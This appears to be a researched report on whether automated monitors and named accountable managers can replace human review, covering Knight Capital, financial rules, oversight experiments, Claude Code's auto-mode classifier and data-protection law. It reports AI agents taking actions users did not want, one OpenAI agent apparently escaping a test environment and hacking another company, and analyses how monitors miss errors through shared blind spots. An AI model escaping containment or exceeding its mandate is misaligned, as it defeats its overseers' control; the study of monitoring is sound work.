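Knight's order router filled each customer order by sending smaller orders to the market until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old router function, Power Peg, relied on a counter to stop sending orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

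In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and Knight had no procedure that required a second person to check. The SEC order sets out what followed on 1 August:

- **From about 8:01 am:** Early orders caused an internal system to send automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.
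- **9:30 am:** The market opened. Seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg without its counter, and kept sending small orders for 212 customer orders however many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recognised that the customer orders were complete, but the router never received that information.
- **After the opening:** Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that had a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool did not display the limit, send alerts or block orders, and its figures became inaccurate because heavy trading delayed them.
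- **During the repair:** Technical staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and those servers began running Power Peg as well.

When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, and would have to buy them back. It lost more than $460 million. Knight's trades made up over half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10 per cent, so other investors got worse or better prices than they should have.

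Knight's software sent emails containing evidence of the fault almost an hour and a half before the fault did any serious damage. Nobody was assigned to read and act on them, so they had no effect. Detection counts as oversight only if it leads to a response, from a person or from other software. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the episode by making the emails part of its monitoring or by having someone double-check the installation.

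More watchful staff would not have been enough, though. Staff noticed the positions after the market opened, but those who tried to fix the problem made it worse. They needed clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, which Knight had not written. They also needed the $2 million limit to work automatically. Knight's unwanted positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a limit connected to the router could have stopped the trading almost at once. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note to brokers from the law firm WilmerHale, lists among its lessons that systems need controls to halt them when they behave abnormally.

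Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Naming someone who must answer

Since nobody can approve each order, financial regulators also rely on people who answer for the system as a whole. Under the European regulation, a person designated by senior management must authorise each algorithm before the firm uses it to execute orders. The firm must keep a record of who made and who approved every material change to the software. It remains fully responsible even if it buys the software from someone else.

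In the United States, Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, requires each firm to maintain a supervisory system and designate qualified supervisors, called principals, for each type of business. A principal must review the firm's transactions, but the firm may use a risk-based system instead of examining every transaction in detail. Software can therefore help choose which transactions the principal examines in detail, but it cannot serve as the principal. Rule 15c3-5 also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply.

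The UK applies the idea to individual managers. Under its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must state which senior manager is responsible for each part of its business. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager personally, but only if it shows that the manager failed to take steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not intend to write special rules for AI and expects firms to manage AI risks through this regime and other existing ones.

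### Second thoughts about the human in the loop

AI agents have made this approach more attractive to regulators. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported on 21 May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought it more important to retain overall accountability. At roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers had already described AI agents as a challenge to the whole idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do (Bank of England, 2026).

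The Bank's deputy governor went further on 30 June, saying in the speech *Agents of change* that relying on a person in the loop for everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic" and that regulators might need more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability (Breeden, 2026). Seers (2026) called the speech a potential shift, after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were enough.

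The Financial Stability Board's consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) accepted that AI might sometimes do the monitoring, but said that firms and individuals "retain ultimate accountability" even when machines do most of it. It also suggested that firms watch for overseers who approve every recommendation an agent makes, since they may be approving without checking.

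The final guidance, published in October, put more weight on human approval. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the board wants closer human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear triggers for when an agent must ask a person for permission. The board also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", warning that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked another AI company, one of several incidents that worried policymakers.

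The change is consistent with what officials said in the spring, because a person can approve a few large or unusual actions without approving all of them, much as a designated person at a trading firm must authorise an order that the limits have blocked. But the change suggests that the board did not think accountability was enough by itself.

### Can an answerable person replace a reviewing one?

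The argument for replacing human review of individual orders with automated controls is that the controls can check every order, which a reviewer cannot, and a manager who may lose a career over a failure has good reason to pay for proper ones. A manager can also act on patterns. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send erroneous orders. A manager responsible for all its systems might have asked, while a person reviewing individual orders would probably have had no reason to.

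Yet Knight already had people who answered for its controls. They had a reason to want good controls, but they did not know that the controls were missing. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certificate, relying on a report in which eight senior employees gave similar assurances. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls did comply. The chief executive did not notice the difference, and all nine believed that Knight was complying. The reviews behind the certificate never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight also had a financial motive to be careful, since its loss was almost forty times the settlement.

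Another objection is that holding a named manager responsible can be unfair. If software makes the decisions and no one can follow them, the manager may just be the person the firm has arranged to blame, the "liability sponge" that Crootof and colleagues describe. An employee watching Knight's monitoring tool that morning would have been in this position, because the tool showed late figures and no limits, and the employee would have had no instructions on when to disconnect the router. Punishing that employee would have been unjust and would not have made another failure less likely.

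The objection applies much less to whoever chose to rely on such a tool. That person could have connected the limits to the router, put someone in charge of the emails and written the missing instructions. The UK test of reasonable steps makes roughly this distinction, because managers are judged on what they could have done and are not liable for every bad result. A firm should therefore name someone with the power to set the limits, pay for testing and switch the system off, and the time to do so. Making that person accountable can then substitute for having someone review each order, provided that the automatic limits work and someone is on duty to respond.

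It is harder to tell which steps are reasonable with AI. Price limits are familiar, and a regulator can ask why a firm had none. There is less agreement on how much testing a manager should demand of an agent that may pursue its goal in an unforeseen way. According to Ropes & Gray, a committee of MPs asked the FCA in January 2026 to publish guidance by the end of the year, covering the level of accountability and assurance it expects. The FCA has since published findings on good practice in the use of AI, but Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), an opinion article from November, criticises them for revealing little about what the regulator expects. Until managers know that, some may be blamed for omitting precautions nobody had told them to take, while others may escape blame because no standard existed.

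It may be impossible to hold any person accountable for some failures. Breeden warned that AI agents at different firms could respond to the same trigger in similar ways and make a market fall faster. Every manager involved might have taken all reasonable steps, since none controls the other firms' agents. Breeden suggested exploring safeguards that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. A public authority or an exchange would have to decide in advance when those safeguards should operate, because no single firm could make that decision.

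## How well people and AI monitors catch errors

European trading rules require human monitoring alongside automatic limits because the limits may miss something. This helps only if people notice problems and respond well. Their performance is also the baseline for any substitute. Far more automated monitors could replace a human overseer who catches one error in seven than one who catches nearly every error.

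### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argued that legislators had let governments use algorithms on the condition that people oversee them, without examining whether people could do so. Wilson, Swana and colleagues quote Green's phrase for this, "an uninterrogated assumption", in *Humanwashing* (2026).

Green's more serious criticism was that such policies can do harm. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use software that wrongly rejects one claim in ten. If the software acted alone, critics would probably demand proof that it worked. Once the agency appoints an employee to review the rejections, that pressure eases, even if the employee upholds nearly all of them. The agency can then use flawed software and blame the employee for its mistakes. Wilson and colleagues add that a nominal reviewer can weaken a claimant's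 legal position, because some European data protection rights cover only decisions made without human involvement.

Green's argument is a reason to demand evidence from anyone who proposes a form of oversight, human or automated. An agency could use an untested monitor to excuse a flawed system as easily as it could use a human overseer, and the monitor's statistics might look more convincing than an employee's signature.

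### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run an experiment on whether human overseers prevent discrimination by AI. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose between job or loan applicants (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had done two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair, knowing both applicants' age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. Each professional's pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had solved, or how much that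 applicant had repaid.

The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment with three groups of professionals. A control group of 460 chose without AI, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the professionals that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

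Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI, it became a bias against women, most clearly among male professionals. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italians.

This was not automation bias in the usual sense, because the professionals did not follow the AI very often. Even when it strongly preferred one applicant, they agreed only about 55 per cent of the time, and a coin toss would have agreed half the time. Nor did they put their independence to good use:

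| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repaid by the applicant they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Loan repaid by the applicant the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums solved by the applicant they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the applicant the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Professionals without AI did about as well as random selection, and access to AI did not improve their choices. The table probably overstates the AI's advantage, because the researchers tested the models on the same applicants they had trained them on. But *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, cites similar evidence from real workplaces. In a study of 15 service-sector firms, managers who made exceptions more often made worse hires on average.

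The experiment shows that giving a person the final choice does not by itself prevent discrimination. It is weaker evidence about trained overseers whose job is to prevent discrimination, because these professionals did not have that job. The researchers also paid them for picking productive applicants, so rejecting the generic AI's advice cost them money on average. In later interviews, 13 of them put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

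People also follow AI far more readily in some settings than in others. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time, while people without AI chose equally across groups. A bank therefore cannot assume that its analysts will make errors at the rate found in someone else's experiment.

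Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. Overall, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person lowered performance where the AI outperformed people, but the combination did better in the other cases. If that pattern holds, human review of each decision will become harder to justify on accuracy alone as AI improves.

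### Confident reviewers who miss errors

A more recent experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent, which writes and edits programs by itself. Each person was given six Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a defect that made the supplied checks fail in another third, and had a "silent" defect that the checks missed in the rest. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

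Participants fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They readily recognised the faulty code when the checks failed.

Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself, so this does not prove that reviewing more slowly works better.

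A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but this pattern could be a problem for anyone who oversees a reliable system, because most of what that person sees is correct.

Medical evidence supports this. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, where automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that reviewing finished output cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, and argues for closer human supervision while the agent is working. That may help with a slow task, but a person could not supervise thousands of blocked payments a day this way.

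### Why a checklist is not enough

Reviewers can be confident and wrong, so an organisation cannot rely on their word that its oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether it does.

An auditor could use a checklist that asks whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, has been trained on the system's limits, and has a stop button. These questions are easy to answer and to compare across firms, but an overseer can pass all of them and still miss most errors. The people in the coding experiment would have done well on such a checklist, since they knew that the checks were incomplete, could read and change the code, and could run their own tests. They missed 61 per cent of the silent defects.

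The alternative is to test the overseers while they monitor the system for a set period. Researchers would record whether the overseers noticed bad outputs, stepped in when they should, and overrode the system correctly. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing reviewers who work without AI, those who see its prediction, and those who also see supporting evidence. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take, how often they correct the system, and how serious the remaining errors are.

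Such a test has to measure false positives as well as false negatives. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer must distinguish signs of a problem from everything else. An analyst who reversed every block the bank's agent placed on a payment would correct all the wrongful blocks, but would also release every fraudulent payment the agent had caught.

Testing is expensive, and Langer and colleagues doubt that results from one workplace carry over to another. A firm might need to repeat the test whenever it updates the system or changes staff. Some duties also have no right answer to test against. For example, people disagree about what makes a hiring decision fair, and the competing definitions cannot all be satisfied. Yet without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a firm can always explain afterwards why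 its approach was the best available. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by using a test where the checklist gives no clear answer.

I would require more than a checklist from a firm that wants to replace its reviewers, because a checklist produces no error rate and so cannot show that a monitor performs as well as the people it would replace. Documentation can still help find gaps in oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for describing oversight to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

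### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

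In auto mode, a classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) decides whether to allow or block actions that could do real damage. No person judges the individual action, so for those actions this is AI-run oversight. Anthropic's launch account gives these results:

| Test set | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% false positives |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% false negatives |
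| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% false negatives |

The classifier has a cautious first stage and a second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent of the real overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary ones. With both stages, Anthropic accepted a higher miss rate of 17 per cent in return for far fewer interruptions. The 17 per cent figure is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

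Anthropic then compared the classifier with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, since only the text of the prompt had changed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
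| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but it probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers were in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Its data from real use also favour auto mode but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups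 may have been doing different work.

The classifier's results also depend heavily on the test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in a separate stress test on 128 ambiguous scenarios, the classifier had a false negative rate of 81.0 per cent and a false positive rate of 19.8 per cent. Neither the 81 per cent figure nor the 89 per cent figure alone would give a regulator a good idea of how the system performs.

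### Which human to compare it with

Anthropic described a 17 per cent miss rate as a substantial improvement for users who had switched off permission prompts, but as "arguably a regression" for those who approved every action carefully. After making auto mode the default, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

A fair baseline for an AI monitor is what trained people achieve with enough time, suitable information and the power to act, rather than what a firm's overseers currently achieve. UNCITRAL compared electronic records with paper as people actually use it, and American courts compared document-review software with how lawyers actually perform. Doing the same for human oversight would avoid holding software to a standard that nobody meets, but a firm has much more influence over how well its overseers work than a trader has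 over the quality of paper. If a bank gives its analysts ten seconds per case, they will miss a lot and its monitor will look good by comparison. The bank should not be able to lower the standard for its software by neglecting its staff. If no firm could afford proper human review of every decision, the bank should have to show that, and then compare its monitor with the best human arrangement it could realistically run.

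No law required the prompts, so Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to make this change, and users can still choose to approve actions themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This resembles a reversion condition, but it is triggered by repeated blocks rather than by evidence that the classifier has started to miss actions it should block.

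OpenAI has automated a different part of oversight, the decision to stop, and described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For other alerts, OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure does not measure how often the monitoring notices a problem, which would require a false negative rate like the ones Anthropic published.

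### Two checks together

A firm can use both a person and a monitor, but the benefit depends on how it arranges them. Suppose the bank's agent makes 100 errors, of which an analyst would catch 60 per cent and a monitor 80 per cent. If both check every decision independently and either can stop it, an error gets through only when both miss it. The monitor misses 20 errors and the analyst misses 40 per cent of those, so 8 get through and 92 are caught.

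If the analyst sees only what the monitor flags, the monitor flags 80 errors and the analyst confirms 60 per cent of those, which is 48. If the bank acts only on confirmed errors, it would do better with either of them alone. The advantage of this arrangement is that it produces fewer false alarms. Suppose the analyst also wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless decisions and the monitor 10 per cent:

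| Arrangement | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms, per 1,000 harmless decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 60 | 50 |
| Monitor alone | 80 | 100 |
| Both check everything, either can stop it | 92 | 145 |
| Analyst must confirm the monitor's flags | 48 | 5 |

Both arrangements count as "AI monitoring with human review", so a law that requires only that leaves much unspecified.

The 92 per cent is also optimistic, because the monitor may catch a smaller share of this agent's errors than it did in testing. Suppose the bank built the agent and the monitor on the same model, and 30 of the agent's 100 errors happen because that model can't detect a certain kind of forged invoice. The monitor misses all 30. It still catches 80 per cent of the other 70 errors, so its total falls from 80 to 56. If the analyst catches 60 per cent of the remaining 44, the combined figure is about 82 per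 cent. If the forgeries are good enough that the analyst spots only 20 per cent of them, the combined figure falls to about 70 per cent.

In Anthropic's experiment, the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch. Testers refused 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it allowed. Together, the testers and the classifier caught 89.6 per cent, barely more than the classifier alone and slightly less than the 90.5 per cent expected if their errors had been independent.

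The experiment cannot show whether the classifier shares the agent's blind spots, because the researchers chose the dangerous commands themselves. The 52 real actions are more relevant because they came from the agent. But Anthropic collected them from cases that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so the set could not include an error that nobody noticed. The bank would face the same problem if it tested its monitor only on complaints and known frauds. It could reduce the problem by building the monitor on a different model and by having skilled analysts examine a random sample of the decisions that both systems had passed.

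### What a low human score justifies

Evidence that people miss most errors may be a reason to give them different work rather than replace them. Claude Code's users seemed to examine plans more closely than permission prompts, so the bank's analysts might be more useful reviewing the agent's proposed fraud rules than approving thousands of individual blocks.

For catching errors in those individual blocks, though, the human results lower the standard a monitor must meet to replace the analysts. If the bank's analysts catch few errors even under good working conditions, and a monitor catches many more in a realistic test, requiring the analysts to do the checking makes customers worse off. That reasoning covers only the errors the test counts, and Baum and Laux observe that even for safety there may be no agreed measure of when oversight is effective enough. The analysts' error rate also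 doesn't show whether software can give a customer a hearing, be held accountable for a wrongful block, or make the bank hesitate before a grave decision.

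## Laws that require a human in decisions about individuals

Some laws give people a right to a human decision, or to human review of an automated one, regardless of error rates. A bank might therefore break the law even if it proved that its automated monitor catches far more errors than its analysts. When applying these laws, it is usually hard to decide whether a person who was present actually took part.

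Suppose Elena Marsh applies to a bank for a personal loan of €15,000. The bank's software scores applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 50. Marsh scores 41 because the software has counted her shop's monthly €900 payment for furniture storage as a personal debt. Anyone who read six months of her bank statements would notice the mistake.

### "Based solely on automated processing"

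Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU Court of Justice reads this right as a ban, so it protects people even if they never object.

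The ban has three exceptions. The bank may automate the decision if that is necessary for a contract with Marsh, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. If the bank relies on the contract or her consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

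If a loan officer genuinely takes part in the original decision, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the software decides alone under the contract or consent exception, Marsh can ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

Suppose the bank adds a second AI that rechecks every refusal and corrects 95 per cent of the wrong ones. The decision is still solely automated, because the second check is automated too. "Solely" describes how the bank reached the decision, not how often such decisions are right. Even a second AI that never made a mistake would not change the bank's legal position, because Article 22 sets no error rate below which the ban stops applying.

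The second AI still has some legal value as an extra safeguard. The preamble calls for measures to correct inaccuracies and minimise the risk of error, and an automated recheck could be one of them. But the bank would still need an exception, and Marsh could still ask for a person where the contract or consent exception applied.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice considered how the law applies when software produces a score and someone else makes the final decision. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

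The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges were also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

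After SCHUFA, involving a person at the bank may not be enough. Baum and Laux note that whether a score legally counts as a decision is a separate question from what causal role the person played. If an outside agency had scored Marsh and the bank's loan officer nearly always followed its scores, the agency would have made an automated decision about her even though a person at the bank signed the refusal.

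The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. Agreement rates alone cannot show whether a lender relies that heavily, since an officer who reads every file may also agree with most of the scores.

### When a human reviewer does not count

In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warn companies against "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data, and the review must be more than a token gesture. If someone routinely applies automated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

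Suppose the bank gives one employee 400 recommended refusals to confirm in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each, which is not enough to read six months of statements. If the employee also needs a manager's permission to approve anyone who scores below 50, they lack the authority to overturn those refusals as well as the time to review them. The decisions would still be solely automated, even though an employee confirms each one.

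The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar result in 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and said that staff on a risk team had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained the staff's qualifications. A lower court had accepted the same review two years earlier, so companies cannot always predict whether a court will accept their human review.

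A signature can also mislead a court deciding who was at fault. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises a paper on Spanish and French law which proposes four conditions for effective human control: access to relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and the power to intervene. Without these, the person who signed may not be the one who controlled the decision. The paper adds that blame does not then pass automatically to the company, because a court must still determine who controlled the relevant conditions.

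### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The changes would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which companies may make them. The three exceptions would have stayed, but the contract exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

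Marsh could argue today that automation was not necessary for her loan contract, because the bank could have asked an employee to decide. With that phrase, the proposal would rule out this argument. The change would have helped the bank automate the refusal, but she could still have demanded human intervention afterwards.

Member state governments seem unwilling to make the change. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the compromise text under discussion in the Council appeared to have dropped it. By June, the package's two parts had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Negotiators had provisionally agreed on the AI part in May, but the GDPR changes are in a separate bill. Companies have to follow the existing Article 22 until the Parliament and Council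 agree on that bill.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has relaxed the ban on solely automated decisions and defined them in statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling.

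For most significant decisions, a British bank no longer needs one of the three European exceptions. The bank can let software refuse Marsh if it tells her about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions based on sensitive data are still more tightly restricted.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explained what it expects of reviewers in AI guidance that predates the Act. Reviewers must weigh up and interpret the software's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. An AI reviewer might do much of the weighing, but its review would not be human involvement.

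Ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful and when it does not. They could use this power to set minimum standards, such as time per case, or to approve a form of review that a court might otherwise have rejected. A regulation that counted a second AI as human involvement would stretch the wording much further, and a court might well strike it down.

### Colorado's presumption

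The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers software that "materially influences" consequential decisions in areas such as lending, jobs, housing, insurance and health care. It applies whether or not a person is also involved in the decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, which it can do just by scoring or ranking people. The statute excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it would probably not cover the bank's payment-blocking agent, but it would cover Marsh's loan.

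If the law applies, the bank must tell Marsh within thirty days what it decided and what role the software played. She can correct inaccurate personal data but not the score itself, so she could dispute the €900 "debt" but not the 41. She can also ask for meaningful human review, which the bank must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be an individual who:

- has authority to approve, change or override the decision,
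- is trained for the task and considers the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- does not default to the software's output, and
- has enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors.

The Attorney General's rules, adopted in November 2026, address the harder problem of proving that the initial human review was real. The adopted text, quoted in the recruiting newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if it gave "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about the person and the company reviewed it before or during the decision. The presumption therefore applies if an officer saw Marsh's 41 before refusing her.

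The bank can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. Relevant evidence includes an independent review of substantial information other than the score, enough time and authority to carry it out, expertise in the subject, and a decision that differed from the software's recommendation. In the rules' example, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, while a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

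A second AI's agreement with the first cannot provide any of this evidence, because all of it concerns what a person did. The second AI's output might be another score to which the presumption applies. Software can still help with the proof, for example by recording which statements the officer opened and for how long, although opening a statement does not prove that the officer read it.

According to Ogletree Deakins, the Attorney General had considered a draft standard that would have let employers rebut the presumption with stronger evidence, by showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Such a record is hard to fake later and rules out automation bias in that judgment. It also takes time, since the decision-maker must assess each file before learning which ones the software rates as easy.

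Business groups wanted a weaker presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state should narrow the presumption to match the statute. Crenshaw also complained that the Attorney General's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind anyone. The businesses have a point about the wording, since a score that an officer saw and ignored did not affect the outcome. But without the presumption, Marsh would have to prove what the bank's officer did, which only the bank knows.

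The rules are stricter for appeals. If Marsh asks for human review, the bank must confirm her request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". The ban prevents a second score from swaying the reviewer, but it may also stop the reviewer from using AI to search a long file.

The new rules are not yet final, and enforcement is on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI, according to Staney. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

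California's privacy rules, which also start in January, are closer to the European model. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A lender that arranged such a review of Marsh's file would fall outside California's rules, but in Colorado it would have to be ready to prove that the review took place and was independent of the score.

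### One refusal under four arrangements

The table applies the European, British and Colorado tests to Marsh's refusal, assuming that the bank's own software produced her score.

| How the bank refuses her | EU | UK | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Solely automated, needs an exception | Solely automated, allowed with safeguards | Law applies |
| Software, then an AI reviewer | Solely automated, needs an exception | Solely automated, allowed with safeguards | Law applies |
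| Software, then a 72-second human sign-off | Very probably solely automated | Very probably no meaningful involvement | Law applies, bank unlikely to rebut the presumption |
| Software, then an officer who studies her file and can approve her | Not solely automated | Meaningful involvement | Law presumed to apply, bank can probably rebut |

If software alone decides, nobody notices the storage payment unless Marsh appeals. An AI reviewer that read the statements itself might match the payment to the shop's account and approve the loan within a minute. If it relied on the first system's list of debts instead, it would repeat the mistake, and its agreement would not improve the bank's legal position.

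The 72-second sign-off is the worst arrangement for her. The employee is no more likely than the software to find the mistake, and the bank may tell her that a person decided, which could discourage her from using rights she still has.

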